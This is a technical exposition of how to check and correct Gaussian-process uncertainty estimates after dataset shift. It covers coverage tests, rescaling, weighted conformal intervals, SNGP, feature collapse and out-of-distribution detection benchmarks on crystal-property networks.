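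The average signed error detects a constant offset better than the sum of squares does. If every answer shifts by half a predicted standard deviation, the average of 50 standardized errors moves by 3.5 of its own standard deviations. The sum of squares rises only from 50 to 62.5, which could easily be chance.

Both checks go wrong if the GP understates its uncertainty on familiar data. If the true variance is twice the stated one, the sum of squares averages 100 even without a shift. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) shows the same problem in a test that lets the user check the result after every new label without raising the false-alarm rate. That guarantee depends on the GP's stated distribution being correct, and false alarms rose sharply in simulations where the variance was understated. Any such test is therefore worth running first on held-out familiar labels.

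When labels arrive continuously, the user can keep a running total of evidence for a change. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection* does this with the errors of a system that predicts vehicle paths. At each step, the method adds a score that tends to be negative for ordinary errors and positive for errors above a chosen minimum shift, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A small but lasting change eventually pushes the total past the threshold, even if no single error is large enough to trigger an alarm.

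The user can test for a concept shift directly by relabeling a few old inputs. Rerunning DFT on ten training crystals with the settings used for the new data shows whether the labels have changed. The result doesn't depend on the features or the kernel. An engineer could park the aircraft at known distances from the centerline and compare the network's estimates with those distances.

A user who labels only the inputs that set off the alarm can measure how many of the alarms were useful, but will get a misleading estimate of overall accuracy. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs set off the alarm, and the errors are unacceptable for 40% of those and 2% of the rest. The user would estimate that 40% of all predictions are bad, when the overall rate is 3.9%, and would miss 190 of the 390 bad predictions.

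## Checking the size of the uncertainty after a shift

An alarm only requires the uncertainties to be ranked correctly, but other decisions also depend on their size. Suppose an engineer needs a crystal with a bulk modulus above 200 GPa, and a GP predicts 230 GPa with a standard deviation of 10 GPa. If that standard deviation is correct, the chance that the crystal's bulk modulus is below 200 GPa is about 0.1%. If the correct standard deviation is three times as large, the chance is 16%.

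### Ranking and size

**Interval coverage** is the share of true answers that fall inside the stated intervals. A GP's 95% interval extends 1.96 predicted standard deviations on each side of the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve but are twice as large as predicted, the interval extends only 0.98 true standard deviations on each side and covers about 67% of cases. If they are three times as large, it covers about 49%. The predicted uncertainties may still rank the predictions perfectly, because doubling or tripling every error doesn't change which predictions are worse.

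Fifty labels from the new data are enough to detect errors twice as large as the stated uncertainty, since only about 33 or 34 labels would fall inside the 95% intervals instead of the expected 47 or 48. If the errors were only 20% larger than stated, coverage would drop to 90%, or 45 labels out of 50, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

Some predictors, such as assessors, which predict whether an AI model will pass a test item, output a probability instead of an interval. The usual measure for these is the **expected calibration error**. The user sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, finds the difference between the average stated probability and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and makes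 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. A low value doesn't make a predictor useful because, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, a predictor that states the overall base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one input from another.

A **risk-coverage curve** shows how well the uncertainties rank the predictions by error. Here "coverage" is the share of predictions the user accepts, starting with the most certain, and "risk" is their average error. Suppose four crystals, in order of increasing uncertainty, have errors of 5, 10, 20 and 45 GPa. The average error is 20 GPa if the user accepts all four predictions, 11.7 GPa after rejecting the least certain one, and 7.5 GPa after rejecting the two least certain. Like the AUROC, this curve depends only on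 the ranking, so a good curve is no evidence that the error bars are the right size.

### Good coverage on average, poor coverage where it matters

Coverage over a whole test set can also hide errors that cancel out. Holzenkamp, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty estimations for Gaussian process regression*, looked for such errors in GPs that predict the energies of five molecules, from benzene to the much larger porphyrin. For each molecule, they trained a GP on 1,000 randomly chosen arrangements of the atoms and measured its errors on other arrangements from the same dataset.

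The experiments used two kinds of fixed features. A Coulomb matrix describes the whole molecule by the electrical repulsion between each pair of nuclei. SOAP (smooth overlap of atomic positions) describes the surroundings of each atom, here within 5 ångströms, and the kernel adds up the similarities between the atoms of one arrangement and those of another. With both, the kernel was an RBF with a separate length scale for each feature.

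Over the whole test set, observed coverage was close to nominal coverage at every level in nearly all cases. The main exception was benzene with Coulomb matrices. Holzenkamp and colleagues then grouped the predictions by their predicted uncertainty and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the errors in each group. With Coulomb matrices, the spread of the errors often matched the predicted standard deviation fairly well. But for three of the five molecules, the average error moved away from zero as the uncertainty grew, so the most uncertain predictions tended to be wrong in the same direction. With SOAP, this bias was smaller, although the spread matched less well in some cases.

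A bias of this kind can greatly reduce coverage. If the errors in a group have exactly the stated standard deviation but an average of 1.5 standard deviations instead of zero, a 95% interval covers only 68% of the answers. Coverage over the whole test set can still be exactly 95%, for example if 90% of the inputs have low uncertainty and their intervals cover 97% of the answers, while the other 10% have high uncertainty and their intervals cover 77%.

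Holzenkamp and colleagues did not test a dataset shift, but a shift would make this problem worse. If 60% of the new inputs belong to the uncertain group, overall coverage falls from 95% to 85%, even though coverage within each group stays the same. A user should check coverage separately for the most uncertain predictions, because new data are likely to contain more of them.

Holzenkamp and colleagues conclude that the GP's standard deviation can identify predictions with a large bias, but that users should not read it as an error range without further evidence. This standard deviation assumes that the kernel is right, so it can't measure errors caused by a wrong kernel. The stated uncertainty also leaves out the fitted noise variance. Including it would widen the intervals, but the errors would still tend to have the same sign.

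The alternatives tested were worse. One trained two GPs on half the data each and used the difference between their predictions as the uncertainty. Its overall calibration was usually much poorer, and it didn't help rank predictions by error, because the errors were about the same size whether or not the two GPs agreed. Ensembles of GPs trained on random resamples of the data also had poor overall calibration, and in some cases their uncertainties were just as uninformative for ranking.

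### Error bars far from the training data

Under an RBF or Matérn kernel, the variance far from the data returns to the prior variance. The error bars there are the right size only if the true values vary around the prior mean about as much as the prior assumes. FLARE's error bars were much too small on the most distorted aluminum structures because this condition failed.

A recent study of galaxies shows how quickly good calibration can disappear. A galaxy's redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, and astronomers use it to estimate distance. Measuring redshift precisely requires a spectrum, so large surveys often estimate it from the galaxy's brightness in a few color bands. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (Paulin, Jung and Benczúr, 2026) used a GP to predict a probability distribution for each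 redshift, and this distribution can be lopsided or have two peaks. The inputs were ten numbers per galaxy: one brightness, four colors and the measurement error of each. A small neural network, trained together with the GP, transformed these numbers, so the features were not strictly fixed.

The 90% intervals were well calibrated on galaxies from the training distribution. Paulin and colleagues divided the test galaxies in each of four datasets into ten groups by brightness, and the intervals covered between 89.0% and 90.6% of the true redshifts in every group.

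They then tested the model on galaxies farther from the training data in feature space. They measured calibration by the largest gap between stated and observed percentiles. If 30% of the true redshifts fall below the predicted 20th percentile, the gap there is 10 percentage points. In the Teddy catalog, the largest gap was 0.4 points on galaxies similar to the training data and 22 points on the sample farthest from it. In that farthest sample, 95% of the galaxies had a brightness or color outside the central 99.8% of the training range. TabPFN-3.5, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, also lost calibration on that sample, but its gap was smaller, at 12 points.

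Part of the explanation is that the model compares each galaxy with 1,000 representative points in the training data. When a galaxy is far from all of these points, the GP contributes almost nothing, and the predicted distribution barely depends on the galaxy. But the GP's contribution shrank almost as much on the most distant sample of a second catalog, Happy, where the largest gap was only 1.9 points. Only 11% of the galaxies in that sample had a measurement outside the central training range. The strength of the GP's contribution therefore showed that both samples were unfamiliar, but not in which one the calibration had failed.

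The model also gives zero probability to redshifts above a limit that depends on the training data. Only 35 of the roughly 76,000 galaxies in the distant Teddy sample exceeded this limit, but rescaling the predicted density can't help with them because the density at their true redshifts is zero. A GP with a Gaussian predictive distribution doesn't have this problem, because it gives every redshift a nonzero density.

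### When the ranking is weak too

The ranking doesn't always hold after a shift either. Tan tested uncertainty scores from evidential deep learning, Monte Carlo dropout and a combination of the two. The tests covered 12 graph neural networks and used held-out clusters of crystals and crystals from sparse regions. One split grouped crystals by SOAP features and, for most datasets, used the number of groups that made the errors largest.

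For each of the six datasets, Tan calculated the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, averaged over the networks. With the best of the three uncertainty scores for each dataset, the correlation was only 0.61 for refractive index, 0.40 for the energy needed to peel off a layer, 0.32 for band gap, 0.25 for shear modulus, 0.22 for the formation energy of perovskites, and 0.15 for the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. If uncertainty and error are related as in a joint bell curve, a correlation of 0.61 means that the more uncertain of two random crystals has the larger error 72% of the time. A correlation of 0.15 means this happens 55% of the time, barely better than chance. These values somewhat overstate how well the scores would work in practice, because a user would have to choose a score before seeing the errors.

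The sizes of the uncertainties were even less consistent. On the hardest refractive index tests, the networks CGCNN and Matformer had nearly the same average error (1.55 and 1.59), but their average predicted variances were 330,000 and 1.2. A few extreme values may dominate the larger average, but the two variances can't both match errors of the same size. Tan ranks networks with lower average uncertainty as better, so a network can rank well for narrow error bars even if its errors are large. Interval coverage would have been a better test. Tan did not include a GP, so the results show how hard these shifts are for other methods but not how a GP would do.

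### Corrections fitted to the old data

A user who finds that the uncertainties are too small might multiply them all by a constant that gives the right coverage on held-out data from the original dataset. The equivalent for a neural-network classifier is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one constant. This is the correction that Ovadia and colleagues applied in the tests where calibration worsened as the images became more distorted. They used 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, after replacing some of its categorical inputs at random. The table gives the expected calibration error on the shifted data:

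| Data | Measure | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet images | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet images | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertisement clicks | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

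Temperature scaling helped on most distorted images, but a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets still had a calibration error of 0.18 or more. On the advertisement data, it made calibration slightly worse. A constant fitted to the old data corrects the ratio of actual to stated uncertainty on that data, but the ratio can change when the inputs change.

Averaging several networks gave a lower calibration error than temperature scaling on both images and advertisements, but on advertisements it was still slightly worse than no correction. Replacing the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network with a GP gave no advantage over two other last-layer methods, both of which had done worse than the uncorrected network on distorted images. In a test that mixed bacterial DNA sequences from familiar and unfamiliar classes, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on predictions with a stated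 probability of at least 90%.

### Rescaling with labels from the new data

A more direct repair is to estimate the constant from a small labeled sample of the new data. From the standardized errors z₁ to zₙ (errors divided by their predicted standard deviations), the user computes

c = √[(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²) / n]

The user then multiplies every standard deviation by c. If the errors are twice as large as stated, c will be close to 2, and multiplying by it raises the coverage of a 95% interval from 67% to about 95%.

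If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the relative error in c with n labels is about 1/√(2n), which is 10% for 50 labels and 5% for 200. A 95% interval covers 92% of the answers if c is 10% too small, and 97% if c is 10% too large. Occasional very large errors make the estimate less precise. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, the relative error in c with 50 labels is about 20%.

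The method assumes that the labeled inputs are a random sample of the new data and that the GP understates every error by the same factor. If the stated size is correct for half the inputs and the errors are three times as large as stated for the rest, c is about 2.24. After rescaling, the 95% intervals cover practically all the answers in the first half but only 86% in the second. The user could estimate a separate factor for each group, but with 50 labels split evenly among five groups, each factor would be known only to within about 22%.

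Rescaling also treats a bias as if it were extra scatter. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low, subtracting the average error from them gives narrower intervals with the same coverage. This works only if the bias is similar across the new inputs. In the molecular GPs, the bias grew with the uncertainty, so a single correction would have been too small for the most uncertain inputs and too large for the others.

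The labels that determine c should not also train the GP, because a GP's errors on its own training data are unusually small. A user who later adds labels and refits the GP should estimate c again. Holzenkamp and colleagues found that how the added labels are chosen also matters. They started with 200 random arrangements and repeatedly added the arrangement with the highest standard deviation. In the two cases they examined closely, this removed the bias from the most uncertain predictions but left predictions with low uncertainty more biased than random selection did. The average error was also worse than with random selection in most cases, although the largest error usually fell.

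### Reweighted conformal intervals

Conformal prediction builds intervals from observed errors without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. In the simplest version, the user sets aside some labeled data for calibration. With 500 calibration points, the user finds the 451st smallest absolute error and adds and subtracts it from each new prediction. If the new data come from the same distribution, these intervals cover at least 90% of the answers on average. The user can also divide each error by the GP's standard deviation first, which makes the intervals wider where the GP is less certain.

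Under a covariate shift, the errors on the old data no longer represent those on the new. The standard remedy weights each calibration point by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common its input is in the new data than in the old. This restores the guarantee of 90% coverage if p(y | x) is the same in both datasets, the weights are correct, and every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old. A new chemical element breaks the last condition because no calibration crystal contains it, so there are no calibration points to upweight.

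Large weights also make the method imprecise, because a few calibration points then determine the interval. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, gives the effective number of calibration points as the actual number divided by the average squared weight. If one feature follows a bell curve and its mean moves by μ standard deviations, the average squared weight is exp(μ²), which grows very quickly. In a simulation with 40 features and 500 calibration points, Pournaderi aimed for 90% coverage with exactly known weights:

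| Shift, in standard deviations | Effective calibration points | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights | Infinite intervals with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 184 | 81% | 91% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 53 | 76% | 91% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 64% | 93% | 38% |

At the largest shift, the weighted method maintained its target coverage partly by giving 38% of the inputs an infinite interval, which always contains the answer but is uninformative. An input gets an infinite interval when its own weight is more than 10% of the total.

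Weighting may produce more infinite intervals than necessary. In a second simulation, the size of the errors hardly depended on the features that shifted, and the unweighted intervals covered 90% of the answers at every shift. Pournaderi therefore proposes computing the weights from only combinations of features that affect the answer. In the first simulation, using a single well-chosen combination reduced the share of infinite intervals from 38% to 8%, with 92% coverage.

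Choosing the wrong combinations can greatly reduce coverage. In another simulation, the shift was entirely along the direction that determined the answer. Keeping only two random combinations of the 40 features, for both the predictor and the weights, reduced coverage to 61%. Discarding features had turned a covariate shift into a concept shift, just as Magpie descriptors do when the new data contain diamond instead of graphite. Reweighting on the remaining features cannot correct this, because they lack the information that distinguishes the old inputs from the new.

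A shift can also make intervals too wide. Pournaderi resampled data on California house prices to favor districts with high median incomes, where the predictor's errors were smaller, and the unweighted 90% intervals covered 96% of the answers. When the resampling favored districts according to a random combination of features, the intervals covered 82%. The weights were known in these tests because the shifts were artificial. In practice, a user has to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Estimating the weights barely changed the coverage in the simulations, but the classifier had the right mathematical form, which a user can't assume.

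Labels from the new data also help here. Pournaderi used 100 of them to choose among several weighted and unweighted methods. In all six tests on house prices and protein structures, the chosen method's average coverage was within 1.5 percentage points of 90%, while no single method stayed that close in every test.

### Testing a correction as labels arrive

A user may already have a correction to test. For example, a chemist who knows that stiff crystals are more common in the new collection may adjust the GP's predictions for this label shift. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* provides a test for such corrections that the user can check after every new label. For each new label, the user divides its probability density under the corrected prediction by its density under the original prediction, then multiplies the ratios for all the new labels so far. If the original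 predictions are right, this product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the user checks it. A product above 20 therefore counts as evidence for the correction.

Testing a known correction can be better than estimating one from very few labels. In simulations with ten labels from the new data, the true correction gave an average negative log predictive density of 1.59, compared with 1.65 for a correction estimated from the labels and 1.79 for none. With a shift of one standard deviation, the test confirmed the true correction within 50 labels in 96% of the simulations. A test with a sample size fixed in advance did so in 99%. If the user proposes a shift of the wrong size, the test may take longer to confirm it, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

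That limit fails if the GP understates its variance. In simulations, the false-alarm rate was 3.2% when the stated variance was correct. It rose to 36% when the true variance was twice the stated one and to 91% when it was four times the stated one, meaning errors only twice as large as stated. The corrected predictions in these simulations were slightly wider than the originals, so unexpectedly large errors favored them even without label shift.

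The user can reduce this risk by rescaling the variance using held-out labels from the old data before the test. Rescaling it using labels from the new data would hide part of the shift the user wants to detect, because a label shift makes the errors larger, which would widen the error bars.

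## Using features learned by a neural network

The last hidden layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can serve as the features of a GP. The user freezes a trained network, runs old and new inputs through it, and fits the GP to the embeddings of the old ones. The network may be an image classifier, a language model or, like ORB-v3, a model of atomic structures. This design is common because the GP works with a few dozen or hundred informative features instead of thousands of pixels.

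The GP also replaces a layer that is badly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's last layer usually computes a weighted sum of the embedding's components, called the logit, and turns it into a probability. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the classifier's confidence therefore depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, not on its distance from the training data. Suppose the embedding is a single number z, the two classes lie near −1 and 1, and the logit is 3z. The probability of the second class is 95% at z = 1 and above 99.9999% at z = 10, where there are no data. With a GP that uses an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1, the expected logit at z = 10 is practically zero, so the probability is close to 50%.

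### Feature collapse

A GP on embeddings can't distinguish inputs that the network maps to the same embedding, whatever kernel it uses. Suppose a network predicts a crystal's stiffness from two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its embedding is just x₁ because x₂ didn't help predict stiffness in the training data. A training crystal at (1, 0) and a new crystal at (1, 5) then share the embedding 1. With an RBF kernel, a length scale of 1 and noise variance 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.01 at both, whereas a GP on the original two numbers would have a variance of 1.00 at the new crystal. The GP on embeddings also makes the same prediction for both crystals, so if x₂ does affect the new crystal's stiffness, the prediction is wrong despite the low variance.

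This loss of distinctions is called **feature collapse**, and it can be partial. If the embedding were x₁ + 0.1x₂, the new crystal would lie at 1.5 with a variance of 0.23, which might or might not exceed an alarm threshold.

Collapse is a side effect of discarding irrelevant differences between inputs, which helps a network make better predictions from little data and causes fewer false alarms. But the network can learn only which differences are irrelevant among its training inputs. Networks trained on broad tasks probably discard less. For example, the activations of ORB-v3 and UMA-S were good features for predicting bulk modulus.

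Liu and colleagues demonstrated collapse with two crescent-shaped groups of points, one for each class, and a separate group of unfamiliar points. An ordinary network mapped the unfamiliar points close to the familiar ones. When they replaced its last layer with a GP, the embeddings still overlapped and confidence stayed high near the unfamiliar group. Limiting how much the hidden layers could distort distances gave better embeddings, but with an ordinary last layer the network was still confident far from the data. Confidence was low away from the data only when they made both changes.

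### How SNGP works

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues first presented in 2020, combines these two changes. SNGP trains the network and the last layer together, so its features become fixed only when training ends.

Liu and colleagues justify the design with a worst-case argument. If the true answer for an unfamiliar input could be anything, the safest prediction gives every class the same probability. The best overall prediction is then a mixture of the model's usual prediction and this uniform one, weighted by the chance that the input is familiar. For example, if a classifier with ten classes would give its top class 95%, and the input has a 40% chance of being familiar, the best probability for that class is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 44%. A model therefore needs to measure how far an input is from the training data. The worst-case assumption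 is too pessimistic for an input that resembles a known class, such as a pickup truck shown to a classifier that was trained on trucks.

SNGP begins by limiting how far each part of the network can squeeze or stretch distances. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a learned correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs. Adding the corrections can then shorten that distance by at most a factor of 1 − α and lengthen it by at most a factor of 1 + α. After B blocks, the embeddings h(x) and h(x′) satisfy

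(1 − α)ᴮ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ᴮ ‖x − x′‖

If α is below 1, the lower limit ensures that different inputs have different embeddings. The upper limit prevents a trivial change, such as slight pixel noise, from moving the embedding far.

To control α, the training program limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At each training step, the program estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen bound c, scales the matrix down so that its norm equals c. For example, if the norm is 3 and c is 0.9, the program multiplies every weight by 0.3.

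The next problem is the cost of the GP. With a million training images, the table of kernel values would have a trillion entries. SNGP therefore passes each embedding h through D fixed random waves:

φⱼ(h) = √(2/D) cos(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

The entries of wⱼ are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and bⱼ is a random angle. Multiplying the waves of two inputs term by term and adding the products gives, on average, exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is the RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 waves in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. With that many waves, the approximation is typically off by about 0.03 for two distant embeddings, whose kernel value should be close to zero. In a test with one input variable, Liu and colleagues found that the approximation behaved much like an exact GP, apart from some ripples.

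The GP has now become a linear model with D weights, and SNGP needs a posterior for them. In classification this posterior isn't exactly Gaussian, so SNGP approximates it by a bell curve centered on the best-fitting weights, which is known as a Laplace approximation. For two classes, the inverse of its covariance matrix Σ is

Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

The Σᵢ on the right is a sum over the training inputs, τ sets the strength of the prior, pᵢ is the predicted probability for training input i, and φᵢ is its list of waves. The program adds up these terms in one last pass through the data. Each training input reduces the uncertainty about the weights by an amount that depends on pᵢ. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so an input near the boundary contributes about 25 times as much as one classified confidently. Unlike in regression, the variance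 therefore depends on the training answers, through the fitted probabilities.

For a new input, the variance of the logit is

v = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

SNGP takes one pass through the network, whereas an ensemble takes one for each member. SNGP divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, before turning it into a probability. A logit of 3 corresponds to 95% if v is zero and to 79% if v is 10. A constant that multiplies all the variances sets the strength of this correction, and Liu and colleagues choose it with held-out familiar data. The constant doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so it has little effect on detection. But a constant that gives good probabilities on familiar data may be wrong after a shift, as with temperature scaling.

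### What the distance bound guarantees

The lower limit is much weaker than it looks, because it shrinks with every block. For a network with ten blocks, the limits are:

| α | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

With α = 0.5, two inputs 100 units apart could have embeddings only 0.1 apart. If one of them is the only training point and the noise variance is 0.01, the variance at the other is 0.02. The bound prevents distinct inputs from having the same embedding, but it still allows embeddings close enough to give low variance far from the training data.

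A much smaller α would give a useful guarantee, but each block would then do little more than copy its input, so the network could not learn complicated relations. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the bound c on validation data. Hofman and colleagues set it to 6 when testing SNGP. At that value, α can exceed 1, and the formula no longer gives a positive lower limit. The normalization may still improve the embeddings in practice, as it did for the two crescents, but the theorem doesn't explain that improvement.

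The theorem also requires the embedding to have as many dimensions as the input, but most networks compress their inputs heavily. A color image of 324 by 324 pixels has about 315,000 numbers, and an embedding may have 32. Any continuous map to fewer dimensions gives the same output for some pairs of very different inputs. Training can only make such pairs less likely among real images.

Even preserving distances perfectly would help only if the original distances were meaningful. A network that preserved the misleading pixel distances in D'Angelo and Henning's digit test would produce embeddings with the same problem.

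Because the random waves give the linear model only 1,024 weights, enough data will determine all of them, and the variance will then be low at every input, even one very unlike the training data. Using more waves delays this but increases the computation needed for the matrix Σ.

### Tests of GPs combined with networks

Liu and colleagues (2022) report that SNGP consistently outperformed other single-network methods in accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They tested it on image and language benchmarks with Wide-ResNet and BERT, which were standard networks at the time. They also found that ensembles of SNGP models performed better still.

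Ensembles remain strong alternatives. In a benchmark that included SNGP, Hofman and colleagues trained networks to classify ImageNet photographs, then tested whether the networks' uncertainty was higher on images of textures and on photographs from iNaturalist, a nature database. An ensemble of ten networks and a method that derives a range of probabilities from ten networks were among the methods that clearly beat a single ordinary network. The single network was already highly competitive at rejecting predictions likely to be wrong.

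Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, left the trained network unchanged and fitted one GP per class to predict the network's score for that class from a 32-number embedding. Familiar inputs have high predicted scores and low variance. Far from the data, the predicted score falls toward zero and the variance rises. The detector uses both changes by comparing the normal distribution that the GP predicts for a new input with those it predicts for held-out images of the predicted class. Chen and colleagues used the same held-out images to set the threshold.

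They prove that the alarm sounds for any input whose embedding is far enough from all the training embeddings of the predicted class. The theorem does not protect against collapse, because it covers only inputs that the network has already separated from that training data. To reduce the risk of collapse, they recommend taking features from the layer with the most dimensions that still lets the GPs reproduce the network's classifications.

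When handwritten digits were the familiar data and the threshold accepted about 95% of them, the alarm flagged 76% of clothing images and nearly all images from three sets of color photographs. When ImageNet photographs were the familiar data and the threshold was similar, it flagged only 18% to 51% of the images in each of six unfamiliar sets. Chen and colleagues report AUROC values of 0.56 to 0.73 for these six sets. Each value nearly equals the average of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar images flagged at that one threshold, so the AUROC over all thresholds is probably higher.

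A detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged at least 61% of the images in five of the six sets, but only 11% in the sixth. It had the advantage of learning from labeled unfamiliar images. Its success suggests that the network kept information about most of these shifts and that the GPs didn't use all of it.

A sparse GP is another way to reduce computation. It summarizes the training data with a small number of representative points, called inducing points, and learns a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at those points. In Liu and colleagues' test with one input variable, the GP's predictions far from the data depended on where the inducing points lay and didn't return to the prior mean. An alarm that relies on predictions returning to the prior mean can fail in this case.

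In *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (AAAI 2026), Lin, Patane and colleagues combined a standard sparse GP with ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The model's scores for these images overlapped substantially with its scores for CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten other classes, so it separated the two sets poorly. Lin and colleagues mainly blame the Gaussian distribution that the sparse GP uses for its inducing variables, which they consider too simple. Feature collapse is another possible explanation, since it would produce the same overlap. In their framework the GP describes the network's weights, so this isn't a direct test of a GP on embeddings.

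Lin and colleagues' method replaces the Gaussian distribution with a more flexible one. It separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.754 for an earlier method that used a Gaussian. The score behind this result combines the network's activations with their gradients and measures how much of the combination lies outside the space spanned by the inducing variables. Because this score is not a GP variance, the improvement doesn't show that a more flexible distribution would make the variance itself better at detecting unfamiliar data. Their theorem guarantees complete separation under a condition that involves the unfamiliar data, so they could check the condition only by experiment.

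### MOOD

The broadest test of detectors on frozen embeddings is MOOD, which appeared in November 2026. Yu and colleagues used five properties of crystals: refractive index, shear modulus, bulk modulus, the formation energy of perovskites, and the highest vibration frequency. For each property, they used up to 15 rules, six based on chemistry and nine on structure, each of which split the crystals into two groups. The larger group supplied the training data and the familiar test crystals, and the smaller group supplied the unfamiliar ones.

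For each division, the study trained four kinds of graph neural network, each from three random starting points, and froze the last hidden layer, which had 64 to 256 units. Dropping divisions with fewer than 50 crystals in the smaller group left 264 combinations of property, rule and network. The study then ran 15 detectors that had no access to unfamiliar examples.

The best detector measures the angle between a new embedding and the most similar training embedding. Its average AUROC was 0.531, and it exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings. The median for every detector was within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing. To estimate how much a detector could find, Yu and colleagues also trained supervised probes, which are small classifiers that learn from examples of both the familiar and unfamiliar groups. On average, the probes did only slightly better than the best detector,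 with an AUROC of 0.543 for a linear probe and 0.542 for a small neural network.

These averages combine very different cases:

| Property | Average of the 15 detectors | Best detector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.522 | 0.569 | 0.599 |
| Shear modulus | 0.524 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0.494 |
| Perovskite formation energy | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
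| Highest vibration frequency | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.499 |

Yu and colleagues say a property has a "method bottleneck" if the probe scores at least 0.55 and beats the average detector by at least 0.05, which means the embeddings contain a signal that the detectors miss. Refractive index and shear modulus meet this definition. A property has an "encoder bottleneck" if the probe scores below 0.55, which means neither probe can find the signal in the embeddings. The other three properties fall in this group.

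The first label changes if the probe is compared with the best detector instead of the average one. The probe's advantage is then 0.031 for refractive index and 0.040 for shear modulus. Both are below the cutoff of 0.05, so Yu and colleagues would call these properties "mixed." The second label doesn't change because it depends only on the probe.

Labeling whole properties also hides how much the settings differ. Yu and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100 times to see what a probe would score by chance. The score with the real labels was clearly better than chance in 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. In some of these, the probe separated the groups almost perfectly, especially when the rule concerned oxides or halides (compounds of fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine). A user therefore learns little about a particular shift from an average of 0.60,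 because the score for that shift may be close to either 0.5 or 1.

Yu and colleagues offer a physical explanation. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a crystal contains, so a network has to keep that information to predict it. Bulk modulus depends mostly on average bond stiffness and density, which a network can predict without keeping the chemical details. Their evidence is that the groups could differ a lot in their Magpie descriptors while the probe scored close to 0.5. If they are right, the network lost a shift that was present in the input.

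The prediction errors raise some doubts about this explanation. When ALIGNN, one of the four networks, was trained without halides, its typical error on shear modulus was about 18% for familiar crystals and about 85% for halides. Its typical error on bulk modulus was about 15% for both. It is surprising that the network predicted one elastic property of halides so much better than the other.

Some of the divisions may contain mistakes. The "cubic" and "high spacegroup" rules should select the same crystals, because both include exactly the symmetry classes numbered 195 to 230. Yet ALIGNN's error on the unfamiliar shear modulus crystals was 0.119 on a logarithmic scale under one rule and 0.081 under the other, a much larger difference than the random starting points would explain. At least one of these divisions probably did not follow its stated rule. A similar mistake that mixed the groups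 in the bulk modulus task would explain both the equal errors and the probe's failure, even if the network had lost no information.

### Detection and the growth of error

The detectors did better where the networks' error increased more. Among the 153 settings in which the networks predicted the unfamiliar crystals worse than the familiar ones, each doubling of the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar error was associated with an AUROC about 0.18 higher for the best detector. The size of the error increase accounted for 45% of the variation in this detector's AUROC. AUROC tended to rise most steeply with the error increase for detectors that rely on distance or density. A user can't apply this relation in advance, because measuring the error increase requires correct answers for the new crystals.

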